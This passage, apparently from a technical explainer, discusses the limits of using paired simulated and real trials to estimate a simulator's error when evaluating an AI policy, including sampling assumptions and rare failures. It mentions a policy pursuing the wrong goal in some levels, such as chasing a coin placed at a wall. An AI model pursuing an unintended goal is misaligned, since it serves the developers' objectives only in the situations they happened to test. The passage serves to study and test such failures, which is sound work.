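The guarantee covers only the population of configurations that the tester sampled. It assumes that the configurations are independent draws from one distribution and that the tester picks the paired ones at random. The correction measured in the 50 pairs is then a fair estimate of the simulator's average error in the rest. If every paired level has the coin at the wall, the correction doesn't measure the simulator's error in levels where the coin is elsewhere, and running more simulations can't fix that. Even the robot experiment only approximates the assumption, because the extra simulated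 objects came from an online collection and the real ones from a set of about 120 toys.

The interval also describes an average, so it can be correct even when the sample misses a rare failure. If the policy pursues the wrong goal in 2 percent of levels, a random sample of 50 pairs has a 36 percent chance of including none of those levels.

If a tester searches for failures and runs real trials only in the flagged configurations, the results can't correct the predictions for the unflagged ones. The tester would need to sample at random from both groups and calculate a separate correction for each. Similarly, a tester worried about coins behind the starting point has to run some real trials in levels with that layout, and the resulting interval applies only to those levels.
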